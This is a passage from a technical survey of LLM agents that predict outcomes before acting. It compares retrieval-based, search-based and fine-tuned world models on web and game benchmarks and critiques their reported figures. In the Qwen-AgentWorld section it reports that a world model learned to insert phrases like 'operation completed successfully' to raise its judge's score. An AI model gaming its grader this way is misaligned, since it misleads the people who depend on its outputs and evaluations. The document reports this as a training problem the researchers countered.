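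Part of R-WoM's lead comes from its ranking step rather than from tutorials. When Mei and colleagues replaced that step with a separate score for each rollout, as in WebDreamer, success on OSWorld fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points. That drop is about as large as R-WoM's whole lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but clearly smaller than its lead with the other two models. R-WoM's advantage over WebDreamer also varies with the rollout horizon.

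The choice of tasks also favours R-WoM. Mei and colleagues included only tasks for which they could find a matching tutorial, which left 87 of 361 on OSWorld and 113 of 301 task templates on WebArena. The results therefore show how much tutorials help when they exist, but most of the tasks had none. To cover this case, the researchers had a language model write about 1,300 tutorials from 2,000 recorded trajectories of other tasks. With these tutorials and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld, R-WoM solved 35.7% of the tasks, compared with 33.4% for the agent that only read tutorials. This 2.4-point lead was about a third of the lead with published tutorials.

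R-WoM prompts the model to use a retrieved tutorial only if it fits the current situation, and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. Retrieval sometimes fails, as when a request to calculate employees' ages from their birthdays brought up a passage about date formats. Mei and colleagues found that in all such cases R-WoM succeeded or failed exactly as WebDreamer did, and concluded that irrelevant tutorials did no harm. However, most of these tasks seem to have been easy. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebArena, R-WoM solved 11 of the 16 tasks in which retrieval had failed, but only about a third of all tasks. An irrelevant tutorial may be more harmful when the agent is less sure what to do.

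### Using a forecast to find evidence

In WorldEvolver and R-WoM, the system retrieves evidence and then makes a forecast. In *MENSA* (Chang, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), the model makes a forecast first, and the system uses it as a search query.

The method needs only a small change to the agent's prompt, which replaces the request for one action with the instruction "Keep going until the task completes." The model writes its next action, then the results and actions it expects to follow. MENSA carries out only the first action. It does not show the rest to the agent as a prediction, because the text may include objects that the environment does not contain.

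The imagined steps are still a good description of what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the task is to make sugar water, and the model imagines moving sugar to a cup, adding water and mixing. A classifier compares this forecast with the goals of earlier successful episodes and finds an episode about getting water, in which the agent turned on a sink and filled a cup. MENSA adds this episode to the prompt, so the agent has a real example that includes the sink, which the forecast left out. MENSA also retrieves episodes that began in a situation similar to the current one. It places the most relevant episodes last, because language models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a long prompt.

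On ScienceWorld, which awards up to 100 points per task, MENSA scored 70.3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The best alternative, SSO, which retrieves skills learned from earlier attempts, scored 54.5. MENSA also came first with six smaller models, although its lead over SSO with Llama-3-8B was only 3.4 points and not statistically significant. On a task from the game NetHack, in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and cross lava, MENSA scored 50 with GPT-4o-mini and the strongest alternative, Reflexion, scored 20. The researchers emphasise MENSA's larger lead of 40 points over SSO.

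The forecasts account for only a small part of these gains. With Llama-3-8B on ScienceWorld, MENSA scored 41.4 when it searched only for similar starting situations, which requires no forecast, and 45.0 when it also searched with the forecast. The order of the retrieved episodes also mattered, since shuffling them lowered the score to 42.8. A basic agent with no stored episodes scored 26.7, so most of the improvement came from having relevant experience.

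Chang and colleagues tried forecasts of up to eight steps, and three steps worked best. In longer forecasts, the later steps became less relevant, and the extra information made it harder for the model to choose its next action.

### Looking things up in the live environment

A store or a collection of tutorials may lack a fact that decides an outcome, such as whether a particular customer still has a valid ticket. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) address this by letting a frozen model query the real environment while it makes a forecast, in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*. The model can read files, list records and search databases, but it cannot change anything. It can also run short programs on what it finds, which avoids copying errors when the predicted result is a long document.

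A model that looks up evidence step by step has an advantage because each answer can determine its next question. A customer's record may point to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to an exception that decides the outcome. Suppose there are three such lookups, each with ten possible results. A model that follows the path one step at a time needs at most four reads. A system that must choose all its evidence in advance has 1,000 possible paths to cover, and the researchers prove a bound showing that it needs close to 900 reads to be right 90% of the time. Real systems would usually have some clues about where to look, so the gap should be smaller in practice.

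In tests on simulated customer-service, app and office tasks, the agent imagined one or more complete attempts and used the forecasts to choose which one to carry out. Its success rate was on average 40 percentage points higher than with a world model that predicted each result from a single prompt.

This method works only where the agent has permission to read the relevant data. A shop's customers cannot search its database, so an agent acting for one of them could use only the pages that the site displays. Rollouts are also harder, because the environment always returns its real, current state. If the agent simulates deleting a file and then listing the folder, the real folder still contains the file, so the model has to account for the simulated deletion when it predicts the listing.

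## Searching over predicted outcomes before acting

An agent can turn its forecasts into a choice of action by following a pattern that Li and colleagues call propose–simulate–score. The full loop has six steps, and the agent goes through it before each real action:

1. The agent proposes N candidate actions for the current page.
2. The world model predicts the page that would follow each one.
3. On each predicted page, the agent proposes a next action and the world model predicts again, until every rollout is D steps long.
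4. A scoring rule rates the rollouts.
5. The agent executes only the first action of the best rollout.
6. The agent compares the real page with the forecast and changes its plan if they differ.

The agent drops the rest of the rollout because the page it now sees is better evidence than the page it predicted. Control engineers call this procedure model predictive control.

Searching more than one step ahead matters when a good first action looks useless by itself. In a shop's admin panel, clicking "Reports" only opens a menu, so an agent that looks one step ahead may prefer the search box. An agent that looks two steps ahead can predict that the menu leads to the sales report. Cheng and colleagues criticise earlier agents for scoring one step at a time and discarding such actions. But prediction errors compound with each step, which limits how deep a search can usefully go.

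### Imagined outcomes

WebDreamer, described in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is an early web agent of this kind. It has no transition store and uses GPT-4o for every step. The model first suggests several actions, then uses a second prompt to remove the ones not worth simulating. It briefly describes how each remaining action would change the page. In another prompt, it rates the imagined result as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages these ratings over several simulations. In one shopping example, the agent could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box, and "Electronics" had the highest average rating, 0.8.

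Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent and with a tree search that explores by taking real actions. The tree search backtracks by resetting the website and repeating its earlier clicks. Live websites can't be reset this way, so their results table has no tree-search scores for the two benchmarks that use them.

| | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
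| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks on copied sites | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on live sites | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on live sites | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |
| Time per task on the copied shop | 88 seconds | 179 seconds | 786 seconds |

On the copied sites, the reactive agent solved 41 tasks, WebDreamer solved 55, and the tree search, which explored by taking real actions, solved 61. WebDreamer therefore achieved most of the tree search's improvement over the reactive agent in less than a quarter of the time.

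On the shopping tasks, simulating outcomes helped WebDreamer more than just having the model reconsider its candidate actions. Gu and colleagues tested this by removing the simulation and having the scoring prompt rate the candidates directly. This version scored slightly higher than the reactive agent but well below WebDreamer.

WebDreamer worked best with a horizon of one step, so its main results omit step 3 of the loop. With horizons of two or three, GPT-4o often imagined next actions that were not available on the page it had just predicted. All the rollouts then seemed to lead to success, and the scores no longer separated them.

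### Discounting uncertain steps

WebATLAS looks up each outcome in its map instead of imagining it. An actor proposes the candidates, and a critic judges them with the looked-up results in view. The agent repeats this for D steps and scores each rollout τ by

Ṽ(τ) = V(τ) × ∏ (1 − U(s, a))

Here V(τ) is the value of the rollout, and U(s, a) is the uncertainty about what action a does in state s. The product runs over all steps in the rollout.

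Suppose one path has a value of 0.9, with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4 on its two steps. Its score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486. A second path has a value of 0.7, but its uncertainties are 0.05 and 0.1, so its score is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.599. The agent takes the second path because it is more likely to reach its predicted outcome.

If each U is the probability that a step goes differently from the forecast, and the steps are independent, the product is the probability that the whole path goes as predicted. The score is then the expected value of the path, if any surprise makes the path worth nothing. This assumption is crude because a surprise after opening a menu takes one click to undo, while a surprise after deleting a record may be permanent, yet the formula discounts both by the same amount. The formula also favours short paths. Ten steps with an uncertainty of 0.1 each keep 35% of the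 value, so scores are comparable only between rollouts of the same length.

Cheng and colleagues do not explain how to calculate U where they introduce the formula. The calculation matters most for clicks that no explorer tried, for which the map returns only a placeholder. If U is 1 for these clicks, their score is always zero and the agent never tries them. If U is close to 0, the agent treats the placeholder as a reliable forecast.

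WebATLAS replans when the real page differs from the expected page by more than a threshold ε. Its planner then receives a short digest of what worked, what failed and which new actions appeared. The threshold has to suit the site, since a rotating advertisement could trigger replanning if ε is too low, and a one-line error message could fail to trigger it if ε is too high.

The alternative is to replan after every action, as the web agent in *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does. The agent uses two fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a planner that writes high-level steps and an executor that turns them into clicks. Replanning after every action raised its success rate on WebArena-Lite from 43.6% to 53.9%. Erdogan and colleagues concede that this is slow, and Cheng and colleagues argue that constant replanning can make an agent forget important context.

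### How much of WebATLAS's score comes from look-ahead

Cheng and colleagues report that WebATLAS solved 63.0% of the tasks on WebArena-Lite, against 53.9% for Plan-and-Act, which they describe as the previous best. However, that figure is for an incomplete version of Plan-and-Act, which scored 57.6% after Erdogan and colleagues also trained both of its models to reason step by step before answering. WebATLAS therefore solved 104 of the 165 tasks and the full Plan-and-Act solved 95. If the two agents were equally good and their results were independent, chance would produce a gap of nine tasks or more about one time in three.

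The two systems also run on different backbone models. WebATLAS extends AgentOccam, which solved 47.9% of the tasks when Cheng and colleagues ran it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 before adding anything. Plan-and-Act uses Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 9.85% before fine-tuning. WebATLAS finished higher, but Plan-and-Act improved far more from a much weaker start, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. It also doesn't test stored experience against a fine-tuned world model, because neither of Plan-and-Act's models predicts pages.

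AgentOccam on the same backbone is a fairer baseline. Cheng and colleagues print the same average for it in two tables, but the scores for individual websites differ between them. Converted into numbers of tasks, they are:

| Website | Tasks | AgentOccam, main comparison | AgentOccam, component tests | WebATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 30 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Forum | 19 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
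| Shop | 45 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| Shop admin panel | 35 | 19 | 15 | 27 |
| Map | 26 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Several websites | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 165 | 79 | 77 | 104 |

The two baselines may come from separate runs. If so, their four-task difference on the admin panel shows how much scores vary by chance. WebATLAS's lead of 25 to 27 tasks is much larger. The whole system clearly beat its starting point, and more than a quarter of the gain came from the admin panel.

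Cheng and colleagues report an average of 67.1% for WebATLAS when tasks that span several websites are excluded. This figure matches all 104 solved tasks divided by the 155 single-site tasks, but four of the solved tasks were multi-site. The correct single-site score is 100 of 155, or 64.5%.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from look-ahead, because Cheng and colleagues did not test the summarised map and high-level planner together without it. AgentOccam completed 77 tasks on its own, 92 with the map, 84 with the planner, and 104 with the map, planner and look-ahead together. If the gains from the map and planner were additive, the two together would reach 99 tasks, leaving five for look-ahead. The baseline's score varied by about as much on a single website. However, the gains may not be additive, and the version with only the map may already have used some foresight.

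The work was presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop and has two versions, titled *ATLAS* and *WebATLAS*, which both report the same 63%. The *ATLAS* abstract reports "sizable drops" without the look-ahead replanner, but the tables in *WebATLAS* don't include that test. WebDreamer therefore provides better evidence that the forecasts themselves help, because Gu and colleagues tested it with only the simulation removed.

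### Facts learned between attempts

A search can also use rules and facts from the agent's own failures. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes LWM-Planner, an agent that plays a game repeatedly. After each attempt, a language model reads the record and writes short facts that would have helped, such as "(1,0) is a hole". A filter replays the attempt with each new fact in the prompt and keeps the fact only if the model's predictions improve. The facts stay fixed during the next attempt.

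Before each action, LWM-Planner searches three steps deep with up to four candidates per step. The model has three jobs, all with the facts in its prompt: it proposes actions, predicts the next observation and reward, and estimates the value of the states at the end of the search. Working backwards, the planner scores each action as

Q(o, a) = r′ − λ + γV(o′)

where r′ is the predicted reward, λ is a small cost of 0.02 per step, γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less, and V(o′) is the value of the best continuation.

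Holt and colleagues illustrate the method with a text version of Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into hidden holes. The agent sees only its own position. On its first attempt it moved down from the start and fell into a hole, which lost it one point and ended the game. Once the agent knew about the hole, a correct forecast gave that move a score of −1 − 0.02 = −1.02, so it chose another. It fell into a different hole on each of its first four attempts, then reached the goal on the fifth in six moves, the fewest possible.

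On ALFWorld, the researchers compared LWM-Planner with two other agents. One was ReAct, a standard agent that writes a line of reasoning and then acts. The other was a ReAct agent that learned the same kind of facts as LWM-Planner but did not search.

| ALFWorld | ReAct | ReAct with learned facts | LWM-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward, 134 tasks | 5.00 | 8.53 | 10.42 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 100% | 98.5% | 91.8% |
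| Tokens used in a run | 35,530 | 74,419 | 827,931 |
| Delay per step | 11.1 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 58.6 seconds |

The total reward favours agents that finish the same task quickly many times over, which LWM-Planner did well. On three tasks that Holt and colleagues examined closely, it needed about eight steps per success, against about 25 for ReAct. But it never solved 8% of the tasks, while ReAct eventually solved them all. For a customer who needs one order placed correctly, whether the agent can solve the task at all matters more than how often it can repeat it.

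The facts account for most of the improvement, raising the average reward by 3.5 points. The search added another 1.9 points while using 11 times as many tokens. The confidence intervals for the last two agents overlap, so the search may have added less than that.

Searching without the learned facts did not help the agent in Frozen Lake. Holt and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches over a language model's own suggestions, at several depths. At depth one it used about 500 tokens per action and scored −52. At depth five it used about 4,900 tokens per action and scored −51, while an agent that moved at random scored −32. An agent with the learned facts but no search scored 2, and LWM-Planner scored 8 with a search two steps deep. Deeper search alone could not locate the holes because the model had no information about where they were.

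The best search depth is also uncertain. Holt and colleagues recommend a depth of three with four candidates, but this setting scored highest in only two of five environments. On one ALFWorld task, a depth of one scored 27.0 and a depth of three scored 15.3, but both scores had margins of error of at least 40 points.

### Using the cheapest reliable source first

Some environments have rules simple enough to write down, and a planner can use these without calling a model. The survey by Li and colleagues includes an ALFWorld agent that combines such rules with a language model's predictions, and credits it with the highest reported success on that benchmark. GATS, which Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, presented in July, uses three sources in a fixed order:

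| Source | How it predicts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | If the action's conditions hold, apply its listed effects | 1 |
| Logged statistics | Return the most frequent effect in past records | Number of records ÷ 10, up to 1 |
| Language model | Guess the result and store the guess for reuse | 0.5 |

GATS moves to the next source only if the confidence of the current one is too low. It then values an action as

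v = p × StateValue(s′) − λ(1 − p)

where p is the confidence and λ, a separate setting from the step cost in LWM-Planner, penalises uncertain predictions. StateValue is 10 divided by one more than the number of steps left to the goal. If the goal is two steps away, the state is worth 3.33. With a confidence of 0.5 and λ = 1, the action that leads there is worth 1.67 − 0.5 = 1.17. Unlike the rule in WebATLAS, this one can make a doubtful action worse than doing nothing.

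The confidence in the second row depends on how many records exist, not on whether they agree, so an action that opened a menu six times and returned an error four times gets a confidence of 1. The statistics also pool all states, so they cannot distinguish a "Buy" click with a full cart from one with an empty cart.

To decide which action to examine next, GATS uses a formula called UCB:

Q(s, a) + c√(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a))

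The first term is the action's average value so far. The second is a bonus that grows with N(s), the number of times the planner has visited this state, and shrinks with N(s, a), the number of times it has tried this action there. The bonus leads the planner back to neglected options, so it is less likely to commit early to a dead end. When two paths lead to the same state, GATS merges them and reuses what it has already calculated.

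Williams and Nowicki tested GATS on 100 tasks with branching paths and dead ends. GATS solved all of them, LATS (a tree search that calls a language model throughout) solved 92%, and ReAct solved 64%. GATS made no language model calls while planning, compared with 37 per task for LATS. In a second test of 120 harder tasks, GATS solved 100%, LATS 88.9% and ReAct 23.9%.

These tests are synthetic, and they gave GATS the complete rules for every action. Every prediction therefore came from the first source, and the planner could work out the solution from the rules. LATS had to guess what the actions did, and Williams and Nowicki acknowledge that this gave GATS an advantage. The "web navigation" tasks had no web pages, only lists of named actions such as logging in and composing an email. GATS also solved every task without the exact rules, but Williams and Nowicki had first filled the statistics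 with records from the same kind of task.

They project that in open environments, exact rules would cover about 60% of predictions, statistics 30% and the language model 10%, but no experiment supports these numbers. Their method of calculating state values also becomes impractical with more than about 20 possible actions and more than ten steps, and many web pages have more than 20 links.

### What look-ahead costs

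The number of model calls per action depends on how the agent searches. In a full tree of depth D, each state branches into N candidate actions. The agent needs 1 + N + … + N^(D−1) calls to propose actions, N + N² + … + N^D to predict their results, and N^D to rate the final states. With N = 4 and D = 3, LWM-Planner can make up to 21 + 84 + 64 = 169 calls for a single action. It makes fewer in practice because it reuses answers to identical questions and stops when it predicts that a game has ended.

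Most web agents follow only one path from each candidate, which costs far less:

| Type of search | Model calls per action | With N = 4, D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 1 | 1 |
| Full tree, model predicts | As above | 169 |
| Full tree, lookups predict | Proposals and ratings only | 85 |
| One path per candidate, model predicts | 1 + 2ND | 25 |
| One path per candidate, lookups predict | 1 + ND | 13 |
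| One path per candidate, written in a single response, then ranked together | N + 2 | 6 |

These counts are for one simulation per path, with separate calls for proposing and rating. WebDreamer averages over several simulations, which multiplies its prediction and rating calls. The last row is R-WoM's method.

Cutting the number of candidates saves the most calls in a full tree. With two candidates instead of four, the maximum falls from 169 calls to 29. WebDreamer's prompt for removing weak candidates takes one call and saves at least two for each candidate it removes. Removing them also improved success, because weak candidates sometimes received good scores by mistake. Some systems adjust the search depth as they go.

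Looking up stored outcomes avoids prediction calls but requires exploring the site first. Chen and colleagues' explorers, for example, used 7 million tokens per website. At 1,000 tokens per prediction, roughly LWM-Planner's average per call, that is enough for 7,000 predictions. An agent that makes 12 predictions per action would use that many in about 580 actions, so a store saves tokens on a site that the agent visits often. Predicting a long web page takes more than 1,000 tokens, so the savings would begin after fewer actions. Cheng and colleagues describe WebATLAS as efficient but publish no call counts or running times.

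Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't save tokens. LWM-Planner used 23 times as many tokens as ReAct on ALFWorld. This ratio is more useful than the published totals, which can be misleading. Dividing each total by the average number of tokens per call gives only about 830 calls for LWM-Planner and 34 for ReAct, too few for the 300-step runs that Holt and colleagues describe.

Program code can predict outcomes with very little compute if it reproduces the environment's rules correctly. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares code with a language model as the predictor in a small simulated environment. Looking three steps ahead with code took 0.03 seconds per episode and scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true rules. Looking two steps ahead with the language model took 86 seconds per episode and scored 0, while a simple rule with no forecasts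 scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. The test treated any unreadable reply from the language model as a forecast that nothing would change, so formatting, not wrong predictions, may explain some of that failure.

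## Fine-tuning a world model

A fine-tuned world model needs no store at run time, but training it takes far more recorded experience than the stores described so far.

WKM and the web agent WMA, both from 2024, are forerunners. WKM trains a model to give an agent general knowledge about a task before the agent starts, then describe the agent's situation at each step. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues trained models to write the whole next observation as free text. They argue that free text works in all environments, whereas earlier methods depend on formats designed for one.

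### The training procedure

The first step is to collect trajectories. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt the training tasks in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld and WebShop many times. This produced 40,000 trajectories from each text game and 70,000 from WebShop. They kept the failed attempts, because a world model also has to predict what happens after a bad action. In their tests GPT-4o completed 99% of TextWorld games but only 29% of WebShop tasks, so the TextWorld data probably contain few failures.

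The second step turns each trajectory into a dialogue in which the model plays the environment. The opening message describes the starting situation. Each action becomes a user message, and each observation becomes the reply the model learns to produce. The dialogue leaves out the agent's reasoning because the environment responds only to actions. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the opening message also describes the hidden parts of the starting state.

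Training then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded observations:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(o_{t+1} | o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t, a_t)

Here o_t and a_t are the observation and action at step t, and the sum runs over all steps of all trajectories. p_θ is the probability the model gives to the text the environment actually returned, and N is the number of tokens in those texts. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states the same objective for a single transition.

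A language model writes one token at a time, so the loss for an observation is the sum of the losses for its tokens. Suppose opening a drawer produces a six-token reply, and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to five of the tokens but 0.2 to the one that names the object inside. The five easy tokens add 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 to the loss, and the object adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61, so nearly all the training signal comes from the object. If nothing in the history reveals what the drawer holds, the model can reduce this loss only by memorising particular houses, which won't help in a new one.

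The last step is therefore to test the model on tasks it never saw in training. Li and colleagues held out 200 tasks in each of the four environments. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched both the observation and a signal showing whether the task was complete.

### One-step accuracy

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared them with seven general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predicted with either no examples or three examples in the prompt. They also added a fifth environment, StableToolBench, in which the model predicts what a software function will return. The table shows exact match:

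| Environment | Best general model, no examples | Best general model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.73% | 77.04% | 99.87% | 99.71% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.83% | 73.08% | 98.60% | 98.64% |
| TextWorld | 17.70% | 49.12% | 70.60% | 70.45% |
| WebShop | 58.80% | 66.09% | 79.05% | 77.24% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.90% | 49.25% |

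With three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best general model in the text games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in WebShop. The two fine-tuned models scored within two percentage points of each other everywhere, which suggests the training data mattered more than the choice between these two backbones.

In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned Qwen model made about one mistake per 770 steps. It received the contents of every drawer beforehand, so it mostly had to apply the game's rules and keep track of what had moved. In WebShop, where a description of the starting page can't include the search results, it got about one step in five wrong.

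Some of the gap between general and fine-tuned models comes from wording, as in the tests of WorldEvolver. Giving GPT-5 three examples raised its exact-match score in ScienceWorld from 13% to 49%. But wording doesn't explain the whole gap. On StableToolBench, no general model scored above 14% for word overlap, while the fine-tuned models reached 79%.

The comparison also gives the fine-tuned model far more experience than the frozen model, which sees only three examples. A frozen model could retrieve many more from a large transition store, so the table shows what fine-tuning adds to a short prompt but gives little evidence of what it adds to retrieval.

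### How much data and how large a model

To find out how much data the models need, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on between 1,000 and 160,000 trajectories:

| Environment | Training data at which accuracy levelled off |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld | About 20,000 trajectories |
| WebShop | About 70,000 trajectories |
| StableToolBench | Still improving at 160,000 examples |

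The 20,000 ALFWorld trajectories amount to about eight attempts at each of the 2,420 training games, and the 70,000 WebShop trajectories to about 18 attempts at each of 3,930 instructions. The explorers with personas recorded only ten episodes per website. Their rules were less complete, but a team adapting an agent to a single customer's website is unlikely to have tens of thousands of trajectories from it.

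In TextWorld, exact-match accuracy levelled off at about 70% as the training data grew, although the game's rules are simple. Li and colleagues could not give the model a full description of the starting state, and the game can word the same state in several ways. Training on more games would not fix either problem.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the text games, 1.5 billion parameters were enough to learn most of the rules, and larger models added little. In the open-ended environments, WebShop and StableToolBench, accuracy kept rising with size. A world model for a system with fixed rules can therefore be small, which saves compute when look-ahead calls it many times before each action.

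Li and colleagues trained their world model for five epochs on four Nvidia H100 GPUs, which is modest hardware by industry standards. Collecting the data is probably harder, since each of the 70,000 WebShop trajectories takes up to 50 GPT-4o calls.

### What fine-tuning recovers internally

A model can succeed at its training task without learning all the rules behind it. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested this in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. Planners here are models that read a starting state and a goal and write a whole sequence of actions. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which an arm stacks blocks one at a time, and on a simple delivery problem. The training plans listed actions without the states between them, so a planner could track those states only by inferring them.

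Emami and colleagues trained separate planners on three kinds of plan, using the same number of plans for each. Optimal plans take the shortest route to the goal. Random walks consist of randomly chosen legal actions, and the goal is wherever the walk ends. Cycle-free random walks are the same, except that they never revisit a state.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, on the planners. The probes distinguished legal actions from illegal ones almost perfectly, whichever plans the planner was trained on. They were less accurate on facts about the state. In planners trained on random walks, they could detect whether the arm was empty but were poor at identifying which block sat on which. Emami and colleagues conclude that the planners recovered only part of the world model.

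A second test used the probabilities that the planner gave to its possible next actions. At a random point in a plan, the researchers checked whether the planner ranked every legal action above every illegal one. They also tried larger puzzles. The results for Blocksworld were:

| Training plans | All legal actions ranked above illegal ones | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks as in training | Goals reached, 6 blocks |
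|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 97% | 0% |
| Cycle-free random walks | 36% | 99% | 53% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 100% | 59% |

The planner trained on optimal plans solved every familiar puzzle but rarely ranked all the legal actions above the illegal ones. An optimal plan contains one good action for each state and leaves out the other legal ones, so a planner trained on such plans doesn't learn to rate them as likely. This is a problem for a world model, which has to predict the result of any action an agent proposes, including poor ones.

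Random walks covered more states than optimal plans did. In Blocksworld, the full sets contained 1,013 different goal states for random walks and 500 for optimal plans. Plain random walks often undo their last move, so they stay close to the start. Removing these cycles lets the walks reach more states, but it also removes legal actions from the data, which may be why the ranking score fell.

No kind of training data was best for everything. On puzzles with six blocks, 72% of the plans from the planner trained on random walks contained only legal moves, but none reached the goal. Its training data covered which moves are possible but included little about how to reach a distant goal. This is less of a problem for look-ahead, because the agent proposes the actions and the world model only has to predict their effects.

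### One model for many environments

Li and colleagues built world models for particular environments, though they also found that mixing data from several environments can help when there is little data for each. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a much larger attempt to train one world model for seven kinds of environment: command-line terminals, software projects, web search, external tools, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. The team used more than ten million trajectories to train two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

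Training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the next token in trajectories and in specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine, because predicting how a hospital's software will reply requires some medical knowledge. In the second, it learned from 7,094 selected examples to reason in writing before each prediction. The third used reinforcement learning that rewarded good predictions.

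The first stage used a modified loss because the model learns little from many recorded steps, such as those where a tool simply repeats what the agent sent it. A program compares the words in the action with those in the observation. If the observation mostly repeats the action, only 5% of its tokens count towards the loss, but all of them count if it is mostly new information, such as the contents of a file. The repetitive steps are kept in the data because deleting them would leave gaps in the history that later steps depend on.

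For the third stage, the team needed a less strict test than exact match, because some outputs contain times and process numbers. A language model scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, and simple programs checked some predictions for correctness. The world model soon learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" because they raised its score. The team countered this partly by giving no credit for such phrases where the real output was known exactly.

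GPT-5.2 scored the models' predictions against the real output on 2,170 test steps, using a scale from 0 to 100. This training raised the larger model's average from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller model's from 47.7 to 56.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. These scores can't be compared with exact-match scores, since the judge accepts any plausible time or process number but requires file contents to be right. Web search was the hardest environment for every model, with a best score of 37.8, probably for the same reason that WebShop was hard for the smaller models.

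Some of what the model learned carried over between environments. Reinforcement learning on terminal data alone raised the model's score for terminals by 14.2 points and its scores for software projects, web search and external tools by 5.0 to 11.8 points.

This breadth makes the model less precise about any one system. A general world model has not been trained on a particular company's database, and the team found that it needs a detailed description of the starting state to be a useful simulator. When the team used the larger model to simulate tools for training another agent, the agent's success on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in 32 applications, fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. Success rose to 36.1% when the simulator had detailed instructions, including errors and incomplete results to return.

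The team also trained an agent to predict observations, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. When the agent's reasoning included an explicit forecast, the forecast agreed with what happened 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% afterwards. The agent, not the separate simulator, made these forecasts and chose when to make them, so the two figures may cover steps of different difficulty.

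### Building prediction into the agent

Developers can also build prediction into the agent itself, as Early Experience does. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose SPA, a method for environments unfamiliar to a language model. They tested it on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), Frozen Lake and Sudoku.

The agent first plays on its own. Before each action, it writes down the current state and the state it expects next. Software then replaces both descriptions with the true states from the game, and fine-tuning teaches the agent to produce the corrected text. The loss is

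L_W(θ) = −(1/Σ M_i) Σ M_i log p_θ(τ_i | τ_{<i})

where τ_i is the i-th token of the trajectory and τ_{<i} is everything before it. M_i is 1 for tokens in the agent's reasoning and answer, and 0 for the environment's messages. The agent therefore learns to predict states and choose actions together. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, with a reward for solving the puzzle.

Chen and colleagues also tested an intermediate version, in which the agent had no prediction training but received a clearer description of the state, such as the coordinates of each box. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the success rates were:

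| Training | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| With clearer state descriptions | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| SPA | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

In Sokoban, most of the gain came from the clearer descriptions, and learning to predict added seven points. In Frozen Lake, learning to predict accounted for nearly all of the gain. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

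SPA depends on knowing the true state. When Chen and colleagues trained the agent on its own guesses about the state instead, its success rate in Sokoban was only 39.2%. A game can supply the true state, but a live website usually can't. Training on Sokoban also did not help the agent with a different game. It solved 15.9% of Frozen Lake puzzles, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model.

With training data from random moves, SPA's success rate in Sokoban was 20.2%, lower than with reinforcement learning alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Blocksworld results, because Emami and colleagues tested whether a model could identify legal moves, while SPA's training is meant to provide a good starting point for an agent that will try to win.

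Learning to predict can even damage an agent. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent to write the next observation in ALFWorld, then measured its success in unfamiliar rooms. They compared this with training by reinforcement learning, in which a prediction earns a reward if its meaning is close enough to that of the real observation:

| Prediction training | Success before training on tasks | Success after training on tasks |
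|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the next observation | 2.1% | 55.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the next observation | 31.8% | 81.8% |

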